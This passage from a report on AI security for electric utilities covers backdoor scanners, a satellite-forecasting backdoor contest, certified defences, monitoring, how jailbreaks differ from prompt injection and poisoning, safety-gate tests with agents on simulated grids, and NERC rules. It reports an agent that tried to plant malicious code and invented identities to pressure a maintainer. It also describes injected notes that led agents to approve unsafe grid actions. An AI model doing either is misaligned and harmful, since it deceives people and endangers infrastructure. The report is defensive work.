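| *EntropyScan* | 96 backdoored, 96 clean | 97.3% | None of 96 | Access to the model's internal activity |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 suspect models and 6 clean ones in one comparison | All backdoored models | 2 of 6, then none after a correction | Parameters, and similar clean models for comparison |

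The two false alarms in the last row came from clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Rescaling the scores removed both alarms without losing any detections. A utility that tests a supplier's model will rarely know all the training settings, so such false alarms could be common in practice.

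Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty about a scanner's false-alarm rate. If a scanner flags none of six clean models, the rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. If it flags none of 96, the upper limit is about 3%.

Microsoft says its scanner can miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner cannot examine a hosted model, so a utility that rents one has to rely on the provider to scan it.

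### A contest on forecasting models

The best recent evidence on time-series models comes from a contest that the European Space Agency ran between May and August 2025. In it, 217 teams examined 45 neural networks that forecast measurements sent back by a satellite. All but one of the networks had a backdoor, and the teams had to reconstruct the pattern that activated each backdoor.

The organisers scored each answer by its average distance from the true pattern, as a share of the pattern's range. The winner's error was 0.044 on the 30 models that counted towards the final ranking. Submitting an empty answer for every model would have given an error of 0.173, and only half of the teams did better. The winning method took 13 hours to process all 45 models, while the runner-up took about one hour and had an error of 0.051.

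The teams received clean training data and a clean version of the model, and they knew each pattern's length and broadly how a backdoored model would react to it. Kotowski and colleagues say that a real investigator would usually not know the length, and that the leading methods would not scale well to less restricted searches.

The top three teams handled the contest's only clean model correctly, but one example is far too few to estimate how often their methods would raise false alarms. Teams also knew that nearly all the other models had backdoors, so they could concentrate on identifying the pattern and had little need to check whether there was one.

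A utility could realistically have a clean version for comparison if it kept its approved forecasting model and checked each update against it. The organisers had this situation in mind. Their review of earlier work found few methods for detecting backdoors in forecasting models, so this kind of comparison is promising but unproven.

### What an alarm means

As in the electricity-theft example, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when compromised models are rare. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 models are compromised, and a scanner detects 95% of compromised models and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. It will flag

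5 × 0.95 + 995 × 0.02 = 4.75 + 19.9 ≈ 25 models

Only about 5 of the 25 are compromised. In general, if a share p of models is compromised, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the probability that a flagged model is compromised is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

which here is 19%. That is a large increase from 0.5% before the scan, so a flagged model deserves investigation, but it does not justify accusing the supplier. A clean result lowers the probability to about 0.03%.

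The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. If the scanner found every compromised model, the figure of 19% would rise only to 20%. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of sound models instead of 2%, the figure would rise to 70%. Buyers should be wary of a scanner whose vendor advertises only its detection rate.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If a second scanner had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, both would flag about five models, and 92% of those would be compromised. Scanners that look for the same signs tend to make the same mistakes, so a different kind of check, such as tracing the model's provenance, would be a better way to follow up an alarm.

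Once owners have confirmed a backdoor, they can try to repair the model, but Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that the repair eliminated by the share of normal accuracy that remained. A repair that cut the backdoor's success from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.85, even though the backdoor would still work one time in ten. For a load forecaster, retraining from clean data usually takes so little computing that repair is unnecessary.

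### Comparing independently trained models

If a utility runs a second model on the same inputs during operation, a difference between the two models' answers may reveal a backdoor that testing did not trigger. The utility can then withhold both answers until someone has reviewed them.

For forecasts, the size of the disagreement provides a simple test. Suppose two sound forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 MW each. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

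30 × √2 ≈ 42 MW

If errors follow a normal distribution, the forecasts of sound models will differ by more than three standard deviations, or 127 MW, in about 24 hours of a year, few enough for an operator to reasonably investigate each case. Real forecasting models often share errors because they use the same weather forecast, so they differ less and the utility can set a lower limit.

The models must not share a source of tampering, because two forecasters that learned from the same false records will give the same wrong answer. In the electricity-theft study, averaging three networks trained on the same false labels gave almost no protection. Even models from different vendors may share a base model. The joint guidance recommends training on different datasets or subsets, but notes that the extra complexity and cost may not be worthwhile for low-risk uses.

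Comparing the outputs of two models can show that something is wrong, but not which model is at fault. A third model can identify the faulty one if it agrees with one of the first two. This method works better for numbers than for text, because two good language models may word the same answer differently.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated number of altered training records cannot change the result by more than a known amount. One such defence divides the records into groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes the median of their forecasts.

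Suppose a utility assigns each training record to one of 51 groups by a fixed rule, trains one model on each group, and uses the median of the 51 forecasts. Each altered record can then affect only one model, so five altered records leave at least 46 forecasts unchanged. When the forecasts are sorted by size, the median is the 26th, and the median from clean data must lie between the 21st and the 31st. If those two are 985 MW and 1,020 MW, the utility knows that clean data would have produced a forecast in that range, even if it doesn't know which five records were altered.

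The same approach works for a fault detector that takes a majority vote. If 40 models vote "normal" and 11 vote "fault", switching 14 votes to "fault" would still leave a majority of 26 to 25 for "normal", so altering 14 records cannot change the answer.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from little data. Two years of hourly records would give each of the 51 models about 343 examples, hardly more than the number of coefficients in the standard load-forecasting formula described earlier. With 11 groups, each model would have about 1,600 examples, but five altered records could move the median anywhere between the lowest and the highest forecast.

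An ordinary fault can also corrupt more records than a guarantee for a few records covers. One week of bad hourly readings from a meter makes 168 false records, which could affect all 51 groups. The utility could assign whole weeks to groups so that a bad week affects fewer models, but each model would then learn from only about two weeks of weather. If the forecaster uses last week's demand as an input, each false reading also appears in two training examples, which can halve the number of readings the guarantee covers.

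Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise during training so that small changes to the data have a limited effect. The noise also hides some real detail in the data. Reese and colleagues call for more work on methods with guarantees, because most existing ways to neutralise backdoors rely on rules of thumb that vary from task to task.

For now, certified training seems best suited to simple classifiers with plenty of data. Its guarantee covers altered training records but not the replacement of a finished model file, which signatures are meant to detect.

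### Monitoring in use

Monitoring checks for unusual inputs and outputs while a model is in use. It can catch behaviour that did not appear in testing, but it may do so only after the model has given its first wrong answer.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a monitor meant to flag inputs that activate a backdoor. The monitor is for a type of language model that fills in the missing words of a text in stages instead of writing from left to right. The researchers set its alarm threshold using 50 clean prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms. On clean models, the actual rate was between 5.2% and 7.6%.

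At that rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day would raise 52 to 76 false alarms daily. That number would be acceptable if each alarm only sent the question to a second model, but too high if an engineer had to review every alarm.

A monitor can also examine a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, describes signals that almost perfectly distinguished prompts that activated a backdoor from other prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had planted the backdoor, which was harmless, and knew what activated it. TrojAI's evaluators had similar success with simple detectors trained on examples of each backdoor in action. A utility would not have such examples, so these methods are currently more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

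A utility should save the model's inputs and record which version produced each answer, whatever monitor it uses. Staff can then run a suspicious input through the last approved version while the utility relies on its fallback procedure. If the two versions give very different answers, staff should investigate the update first.

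## How these attacks differ from jailbreaks

Many AI security tests check whether a user can talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. These tests apply only to models that take instructions in words, and most models that forecast demand, estimate the state of the grid or schedule generation take only numbers.

### Models that take no prompts

Load forecasters, learned state estimators and dispatch networks are not trained to refuse requests, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. A supplier's strong results in jailbreak tests are no evidence that its forecaster was trained on accurate records.

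*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI, separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text and images. It lists poisoning, backdoors and evasion under predictive AI, but no attacks through prompts. Misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on a model's output, appears only under generative AI.

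A model that doesn't take prompts can still have a backdoor. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in the forecasting models used for decisions on local electricity networks. They call the threat largely unexplored in power system operation.

The separation is less clear when a language model uses a forecaster as a tool. If someone manipulates the language model, it may pass wrong numbers to a sound forecaster or misreport the forecast. Jailbreak tests are then useful for the language model, but the forecaster still needs its own tests.

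### Comparing the attacks on an assistant

A language-model assistant is exposed to all these attacks. The table includes prompt injection through a document because people often confuse it with both jailbreaks and poisoning.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection through a document | Poisoning or supply-chain compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user | Someone who can change what the assistant reads | Someone who can change the training data, model or software |
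| When | During a conversation | Before the assistant reads the document | Before delivery, or during an update or retraining |
| Access needed | Permission to ask questions | Control of a document, web page or message | Control of data, model files or part of a supplier's work |
| Role of the legitimate user | Usually the attacker | Usually a victim | Usually a victim |
| Users affected | Usually one | Everyone whose question brings up the document | Possibly everyone who uses any copy of the model |
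| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation, but the user can try again | Until someone removes the text and any copies | Until someone replaces or successfully repairs the model |
| What logs show | The request and the forbidden answer | The document, if the log includes retrieved text | Often an ordinary question and a wrong answer |
| Who can repair it | The utility can restrict access, and the developer can improve refusals | Whoever controls the documents and the assistant's permissions | Usually the supplier, or the utility if it trained the model |

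Jailbreaks take less effort than poisoning or supply-chain attacks, largely because of the access each requires. A utility's authorised employees can already query the model, and a failed jailbreak takes them only a few minutes. Corrupting a supplier's model is harder, but the attacker may never need an account at the utility. Backdoors usually require more access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks on predictive AI that need control of both the training data and the later input.

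The user's role in the attack determines whom the utility should investigate. After a jailbreak, it can suspend the account and question its owner, although someone else may have stolen the password. After a data poisoning or supply-chain attack, the employee who received the wrong answer is a witness, and suspending them would leave the fault in place and might discourage others from reporting it.

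The evidence in a log depends on where the cause of the attack is. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a document can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database treats a user's text as a command. A log that records only questions and answers would omit the document that caused the problem. If the model itself has been altered, the cause is in its parameters, so even a complete log may contain nothing suspicious except the answer.

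### One assistant, three failures

Suppose a utility has an assistant that answers engineers' questions using manuals, maintenance reports and smart-meter data. One of its rules is to report meter readings only as district totals, never for a single household.

In a jailbreak, a user gets the assistant to ignore a rule. For example, an engineer at a utility might word a request so that the assistant shows one household's readings, which it is forbidden to do. The conversation log contains both the request and the forbidden answer, so a reviewer or an automatic check can see what happened. The utility should first suspend the account, save the conversation, and find out which readings the user saw and whether other users have made similar requests.

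The lasting fix is to keep household readings from the assistant unless the database confirms that the user may see them, because a model cannot reveal data it never receives. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024), researchers gave five language models raw grid data and told them to reveal only aggregated information. All five disclosed all the data in the attack tests. Newer models may refuse more reliably, which would help, but withholding the data protects it even when a refusal fails.

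The assistant retrieves a contractor's maintenance report containing text that it treats as an instruction, and its answers about one type of equipment stop matching the manual. The signs are that several engineers complain about the same subject and the same report appears in the logs for each wrong answer.

The first response is to withdraw the report, keep a copy for investigators and find every answer that drew on it. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, 1% of them bring up the report, and the report was there for 30 days, staff have

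1,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 300

answers to check. Any that led to work on equipment should come first.

The lasting solution is to control who can add documents and to limit what the assistant may do after it reads outside text. Training a model to prioritize trusted instructions reduces the risk but does not remove it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents. The review describes prompt injection as an architectural problem that better instructions cannot fix. Handling outside text in a separate context is effective, but makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources. In an older benchmark of 1,054 test cases cited in the review, injected instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time.

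**The supplied model was altered before delivery.** After an update, the assistant gives wrong answers to a few routine questions, although the documents are correct and nobody has asked anything unusual. Other customers of the same supplier may report the same errors.

The utility should go back to the last approved version, or to the manuals if it has none. It should also save the suspect model and the inputs, and alert the supplier. For a lasting repair, the supplier needs to rebuild the model from verified data and parameters. Deleting documents or rewriting the assistant's instructions would leave the altered parameters in place. Further training is also unreliable, because backdoors can survive it.

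Staff cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which of these failures caused it. They can narrow down the cause by repeating the saved question and changing one thing at a time, first removing the retrieved document and then using the previous model version. Each test needs several runs because a language model's answers vary. The document is the likely cause if the error disappears without it, and the model update is the likely cause if the error disappears with the older version. An error that occurs only when the document and the new model are used together is harder to interpret, because the document may contain the feature that activates a backdoor, or the new model may simply be easier to mislead.

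### Cases that blur the line

People often call a document store "poisoned" when someone has added harmful text to it. Strictly speaking, this is not data poisoning, because the documents do not change the model's parameters. But the effect lasts much longer than that of a jailbreak. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers systems that look up documents before answering, notes that such content can persist across queries and sessions.

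The harmful text can be a false statement rather than an instruction. A maintenance report that gives the wrong rating for a transformer can mislead the assistant just as it would mislead an engineer. A filter that looks for instructions would miss the error, so the utility would have to compare the rating with a trusted source.

The survey describes defences at several stages. A utility can check where documents come from, filter the passages that a search returns, limit how much those passages influence the answer, and control which documents each user can reach. Poisoned documents are also easier to fix than a poisoned model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that user-supplied text be kept in a searchable database, because the owner can then change it without retraining the model.

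Agents with lasting memory complicate the comparison further because they may save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If a user's manipulation ends up in those notes, it can outlast the conversation, and if several employees share the memory, it can affect those who had no part in it. Ending the session does not remove the bad notes, so the utility has to delete them or restore an earlier copy of the memory, which is much easier if each note has a date and a source.

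A prompt injection can become data poisoning. If a utility fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations, text injected into one of them can change the next model's parameters. Deleting the conversation afterwards would not undo the change.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, which makes later jailbreaks easier or unnecessary. The person doing the fine-tuning may intend this, or it may happen because an outsider corrupted the data or the owner selected it carelessly. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues examined both malicious fine-tuning and imperfect data selection, and found that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data even with moderation systems in place.

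Jailbreak tests can provide evidence about training. If an assistant refuses 98% of forbidden requests before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, something in the new data or the training process has weakened it. The tests would still probably miss a backdoor that removes refusals only when a particular feature is present. An attacker could plant such a backdoor during training and use it later to jailbreak the model, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a universal jailbreak.

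### How NIST and OWASP classify the attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack occurs. OWASP (2026) ranks ten security risks for developers who build applications on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an appendix links the list to nine other frameworks. Two of these are from NIST, but neither is its attack taxonomy, so the matches in the table are approximate.

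| Case | NIST taxonomy | OWASP list for 2026, with rank |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets the assistant to ignore a rule | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection (1) |
| A retrieved document carries an instruction | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection (1) |
| A model was altered before delivery | Model poisoning, under supply-chain attacks | Supply chain (4) or data and model poisoning (5) |
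| Someone corrupts a document store | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection (1), with some overlap with vector and embedding weaknesses (9) |
| An agent's memory keeps an injected instruction | Indirect prompt injection, if it came from outside material | Prompt injection (1), and the separate list for agents |
| Fine-tuning weakens refusals | Fine-tuning circumvention if deliberate, or data poisoning if someone corrupted the data | Data and model poisoning (5) |

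OWASP uses "prompt injection" for input from either a legitimate user or an outsider, so the term includes jailbreaks. That suits developers, who have to protect the same application against both. NIST distinguishes cases where the user is the attacker from those where the user is the target, which is more useful after an incident.

Corrupted document stores are the hardest case to classify. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning included tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which software stores text so it can find related passages. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition's entry on prompt injection covers harmful instructions that persist in a document store or memory. Memory poisoning is also covered by OWASP's list for agentic applications, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates to December 2025.

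Two utilities could therefore classify the same incident differently. An incident report should state who acted, what they changed and which model version was running, since those facts are useful under any classification.

### Tests on language models in grid operation

The most informative test so far concerns solar power on a local grid. Operators sometimes limit how much power solar panels may export, because too much can push the voltage above its permitted range. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) used a simulated 123-bus grid with 26 solar systems to test whether an AI agent and an automatic safety check could judge requests to lift these limits.

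The automatic check, or gate, calculates what an action would do to the grid and blocks it if the result looks unsafe. It works independently of the agent's reasoning, but it may use the same measurements and network records as the agent. Xia tested several gates on 1,654 requests deliberately close to the voltage limit, assuming an attacker who controlled the data that solar systems reported and knew the operator's model.

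With falsified data, a gate that included a conventional bad-data test approved 95% of unsafe requests, while one that also used independent smart-meter readings approved 3.1%. The second gate also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the limit. When Xia adapted the attacks to each gate, the independent gate approved 20% of unsafe requests. A state estimator with the same meter readings approved 78%, so the protection depends partly on how a gate uses independent evidence.

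These gate results do not depend on a language model. They show the effect of false data injection, which even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not stop.

Xia then used Claude models as the agents. They often compared the state estimate with smart-meter readings without being told to. But both an injected note and an accidental error in the record of which phase a solar unit was connected to led them to approve unsafe requests. The enforced gate blocked nearly all of these approvals. When the gate was available as an optional tool, the agents used it in 93% to 100% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations further, because the remaining ones came from errors in the gate itself.

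*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a similar gate on a simulated 14-bus grid. The experiment used a program in place of a language model and set it to propose unsafe actions 84% of the time under attack, so that figure does not indicate how easily a real model can be manipulated. Of 421 unsafe proposals, a text filter let through 210 and the gate let through none.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Rafy used the same grid model both to decide which actions were unsafe and to run the gate. When the lines' true capacities were 20% below those in the gate's records, the gate approved 30% of unsafe actions. It approved 5.6% when the measured loads had errors of up to 20%.

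Unlike a text filter, a gate of this kind checks the proposed action, so it can stop a dangerous command whether the cause is a jailbreak, a document or an altered model. But it does not protect confidential data or correct bad advice that an engineer then follows. A supply-chain attack could also affect the gate's own software.

Xia also cites NRT-Bench, a test in which manipulation over several exchanges caused teams of language models to lose critical safety functions in a simulated nuclear control room. Like the other experiments, it tests inputs that the models receive during operation. None of these studies altered a language model before putting it to work on the grid, so they don't measure how a backdoored assistant would behave there.

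### Which risk should come first

Attacks through prompts are a reasonable place to start because they need little access, are easy to repeat, and have many public benchmarks. Practitioners have put prompt injection first in OWASP's list three years in a row. Supply-chain risks and poisoning each fell one place in 2026 only because excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too many powers, rose from sixth to third.

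The incident data supports this order less strongly. OWASP examined 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The final ranking weighted the practitioners' vote at 75% and the incidents at 25%. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones appear in public databases.

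That explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon. People who worry about poisoning similarly argue that few cases are known because poisoned models are hard to recognise. Incident counts cannot settle either claim. Misinformation, meaning convincing but wrong output, ranked near the top in the same data, while practitioners voted it near the bottom. Staff investigating a bad answer should therefore consider an ordinary mistake before assuming an attack.

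The argument for prioritizing poisoning over jailbreaks is that an altered model can affect every user, leave little evidence in the logs and require a replacement that only the supplier can provide. However, a poisoning attacker usually needs more access than a jailbreaker does, and no public source cited so far identifies a poisoned model in use at a utility.

Whether jailbreaks or altered models cost more over time depends on how often models are altered, as an invented example shows. Suppose a utility deals with 20 jailbreaks a year at $2,000 each, for a total of $40,000, and an altered model would cost it $2 million. Altered models would also cost an average of $40,000 a year if one occurred every 50 years, but $200,000 a year if one occurred every 10. Nobody has the data to tell which rate is more accurate.

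A utility can still set priorities for each model. For a forecasting model that takes no prompts, the relevant risks are poisoning and false inputs, and money spent on jailbreak tests is wasted. For an assistant that answers questions, prompt-level attacks should come first because any user can attempt one. For an agent that can act on equipment, limiting what it can do should come before defending against either kind of attack, because limits reduce the damage whatever the cause. Similar advice, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," appears in OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted by Invicti.

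## Operating safeguards and legal duties

Grid operators have always had to cope with bad forecasts, broken sensors and generators that fail without warning. Many of their defences work regardless of what caused the error, so they protect against poisoned models as well as badly built ones. These defences miss some errors, and the law only partly covers the gaps.

### Planning for a model that fails

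Saman Zonouz, who runs a power system security laboratory at Georgia Tech, thinks utilities should plan for their AI to fail, and he does not expect anyone to build an AI system that never does. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that he wants a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system breaks down or an attacker compromises it. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can mislead AI systems, and he warns that some tools meant to protect the grid give attackers new ways in.

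Scanners and tests can miss problems in a model, which strengthens the case for having a second way to run the grid. The second method helps even if nobody finds out what was wrong with the first.

Resilience requires a utility to pay for spare capacity, duplicate software and staff training, which help only once something has gone wrong. Fallbacks cannot make household data private again after an assistant has revealed it. Utilities that share a faulty model may also need the same regional reserves at once. Cheap preventive measures, such as verifying signatures and screening new data, are therefore still worthwhile.

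Zonouz helped plan a National Academies workshop on AI in the electricity system, scheduled for 26 October 2026, and was due to lead its session on cybersecurity and resilience. Georgia Tech's announcement, published a month before the scheduled date, contains no findings.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. The paper is advisory, unlike NERC's standards, which utilities must follow.

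### Data out, with no standing connection in

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025, which placed AI at the levels of the Purdue Model, also gives detailed advice on limiting the damage a model can do.

CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to an AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. If the data must cross into a business network, CISA suggests one-way transfers and a holding area that staff can audit. Often the model needs only summaries, so the raw measurements can stay on the OT network.

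One of CISA's examples is a maintenance model that can read equipment data but cannot change anything. It recommends when to take a machine out of service. A separate statistical check looks for unusual recommendations, and the system logs every input and output with a timestamp.

This arrangement limits the damage from break-ins well, because an attacker who takes over the model, or the cloud service that hosts it, has no permanent path to the equipment. It does much less to prevent harm from wrong answers, because the model's recommendations still have to reach the people who act on them. A forecast that is too low does the same harm however it is delivered. The arrangement also does not protect models that run inside local controllers, which are already on the OT network.

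### Human approval

CISA advises utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. If a model only makes recommendations, staff can review them through their existing process for approving changes. If it changes control settings itself, the utility should design the system to bring in a person when triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the equipment's state. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

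A human reviewer can stop a plainly wrong action. In an incident outside the energy sector, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the error looks reasonable. Suppose an operator reviews 50 recommendations a day and one a month is wrong, or about one in 1,500. After hundreds of sound recommendations, the operator has little reason to study the next one closely. According to CISA, staff who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, misread its output, or lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. False alarms add to the problem by distracting staff.

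CISA recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses, because an operator who sees only the falsified measurements will probably approve the model's mistake. In Xia's solar experiments, the automatic safety check became far more reliable once it had separate meter readings. CISA also encourages operators to ask for explanations of AI output, but considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT.

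A utility could measure operators' over-reliance on a model by including wrong recommendations in simulator training and counting how many they catch. Operator approval also takes time, so it cannot protect functions that must act within milliseconds. Those functions need fixed limits that the model cannot change.

### Fallback to conventional or manual operation

CISA advises utilities to decide in advance when they will stop using a model, for example when its accuracy falls below a set threshold. Conventional automation or people then take over. Utilities should keep a record of a known good state they can return to, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

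A fallback procedure works against almost any failure that someone has noticed, including a supplier's outage. When Energy Services Group went offline in 2018, electricity retailers in Texas managed with manual workarounds.

Switching to a fallback model cannot help if nobody has noticed the error, and the fallback may have the same fault. A simple regression trained on the same false load records will also forecast badly. For demand forecasting, a safer fallback might combine last week's readings from a trusted source with an adjustment for temperature.

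Such a forecast would be less accurate than one from a good model. If demand was 10,000 MW and the average error rose from 2% to 5%, the forecast would typically be off by 500 MW instead of 200 MW, and the operator would need more reserves. A threshold that switches the model off more readily therefore lowers the risk of keeping a faulty model in service, but it also makes the operator more likely to pay for extra reserves when the model is sound.

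Manual operation also takes practice. A team that has not prepared a forecast by hand for five years may do it badly during a storm. CISA expects human involvement to maintain operators' skills. But operators who only click "approve" get little practice, so regular drills without the AI would help more.

### The power to switch AI off, and disclosure by vendors

Some grid devices now contain AI that the buyer did not ask for and that may need an internet connection. CISA advises buyers to specify in the contract when AI features can be turned on or off, and to keep that control themselves. They should also ask whether the product works on their own premises without a constant link to the vendor.

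An off switch for a device's AI feature lets the utility respond quickly to a bad update. The switch is useful only if staff know the feature exists and the device still does its job without it, so the utility should test the switch before an emergency. If the device's main function depends on the AI, the utility needs a replacement instead of a switch.

CISA wants vendors to describe their products' AI features, say where the models run, and provide a software bill of materials. It also wants them to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if the software has no conventional flaw. Ordinary security notices lack this information, and it could be the most useful notice a utility receives about a poisoned model.

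But a vendor can disclose only what it knows, and a company that suspects a problem may wait until it is certain. A small utility may also be unable to get these terms into a contract. If a warning does arrive, the utility needs its own records to find where it uses the model, which is one purpose of an AIBOM.

### One wrong forecast, from schedule to balance

To see how several of these safeguards work together, suppose a grid will need 10,000 MW for four hours on a hot evening, and a forecasting model trained on corrupted records predicts 9,700 MW. The model's average error on ordinary days is 2%, or about 200 MW.

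| Stage | What happens | Does anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Review, the day before | An operator compares the forecast with a second one and with similar days | Probably not, since 300 MW is only 1.5 times the usual error |
| Scheduling, the day before | The scheduler arranges 9,700 MW of generation and 1,000 MW of reserves | No, because the schedule matches the forecast |
| Afternoon | Demand runs above the plan, and operators start fast gas units | Yes, but it looks like an ordinary error |
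| Real-time balancing | Automatic controls use reserves to cover any remaining gap | Yes, within seconds, but the cause is not visible |
| Accuracy report, the next day | The day's average error rises from 2% to about 2.2% | Only if the report treats hot evenings separately |

Real-time balancing is the strongest of these barriers because it does not depend on the day-ahead forecast. When frequency falls, automatic controls raise the output of generators holding reserves. This works whatever caused the forecast error, as long as measurements are accurate and there are enough reserves.

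The error still costs money. If power from the fast units costs $60 more per megawatt-hour than power arranged the day before, the extra cost is

300 MW × 4 hours × $60 = $72,000

and twenty such evenings would cost $1.44 million. The grid also has less protection for a while. If the gas units start late, covering the gap leaves 700 MW of reserves instead of 1,000, so the sudden loss of a large power station would be harder to handle.

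A forecast 300 MW too high would be safer for the grid but harder to spot, because nobody would have to start an emergency unit and staff would have less reason to investigate. An error of 2,000 MW would stand out at the first stage, since the forecast would be far from every comparable day.

The fallback threshold would not help in this case. If the utility stops using the model when the average daily error passes 4%, a day at 2.2% would not trigger the fallback.

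### Bias too small to notice

A small, constant bias is even harder to see. Suppose an uncorrupted model's daily forecast errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 2.5%, and corrupted records then raise every forecast by 1%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their average size rises only from 2.0% to about 2.2%, because the bias makes some errors larger and others smaller.

A better test keeps the plus and minus signs. Over n days, random errors mostly cancel and the bias does not. If σ is the standard deviation and b the bias, the bias reaches three times the random error of the average when

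n = (3σ / b)² = (3 × 2.5 / 1)² ≈ 56 days

Errors on neighbouring days are often similar because the same weather can last for days, so the real wait would be longer. If average demand is 8,000 MW and each unneeded megawatt-hour costs $5, the bias costs $9,600 a day, or about $540,000 over 56 days.

Checking signed errors by hour, season and location can find a bias sooner if it is concentrated in one of those categories, but more checks also produce more false alarms.

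### Which rules are binding

Few laws require any of this by name. The table shows how far the main rules extend to AI.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover models? | Does it cover training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-010, on changes to systems | In force | Only through the software that contains them | No |
| NERC CIP-013, on suppliers | In force | Only as part of a vendor's product | No |
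| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| US incident reporting law (CIRCIA) | Final rule under White House review on 10 November | Possibly, if an incident is serious enough | Possibly, on the same condition |
| US order on foreign grid equipment | In force, with detailed rules due in December | Possibly, as software associated with equipment | It does not mention them |

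### NERC's standards and model updates

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory in the United States, centre on computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A learned state estimator in a control room might well qualify, but a day-ahead forecaster probably would not, since operators have hours to correct its errors. An assistant that searches manuals usually would not qualify either.

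The fourth version of CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline for covered systems of high or medium importance. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source applications with their versions, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. Before changing the baseline, the utility must authorise the change and identify which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, the utility must check those controls, and it has 30 days to update its records. It must also verify the source and integrity of most new software when the supplier provides a way to do so.

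The standard does not mention AI models, so whether an update triggers these duties depends on how it arrives.

| Change | Does it alter the baseline? |
|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new application version with a new model inside | Yes, because the version changes |
| The vendor replaces the model's parameters but not the application | Unclear, because parameters are not on the list |
| The vendor changes a model that runs on its own servers | Probably not, because the utility installs nothing |
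| The utility retrains its own model | Unclear, and it may depend on whether the model counts as custom software |

Keirsten Brager of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber likewise says that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behaviour without altering the CIP-010 baseline. She adds that review can miss features that a vendor activates long after the purchase, and new data sources that staff link to a tool already in use. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on these standards, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its reading fits the list of baseline items.

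Even when a model update triggers CIP-010, the utility may not test the model's outputs. The required checks cover security controls such as access restrictions, and for the most important systems the utility must also test the change in a separate environment first. A model that forecasts 300 MW too low could pass all of these checks.

CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for managing security risks from suppliers. For purchases of covered systems, the plan must address six subjects, including notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, and verification of software and patches. Under a contract with such terms, a vendor that learned someone had tampered with its model would probably have to report an incident, but a vendor that carelessly trained on bad data might not, because nobody attacked it and the software has no ordinary vulnerability.

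CIP-013 also regulates the utility, not the vendor. The utility must carry out its supply-chain risk management plan, but it does not have to renegotiate existing contracts, and the standard does not set the contract terms that the vendor accepts.

### The EU AI Act

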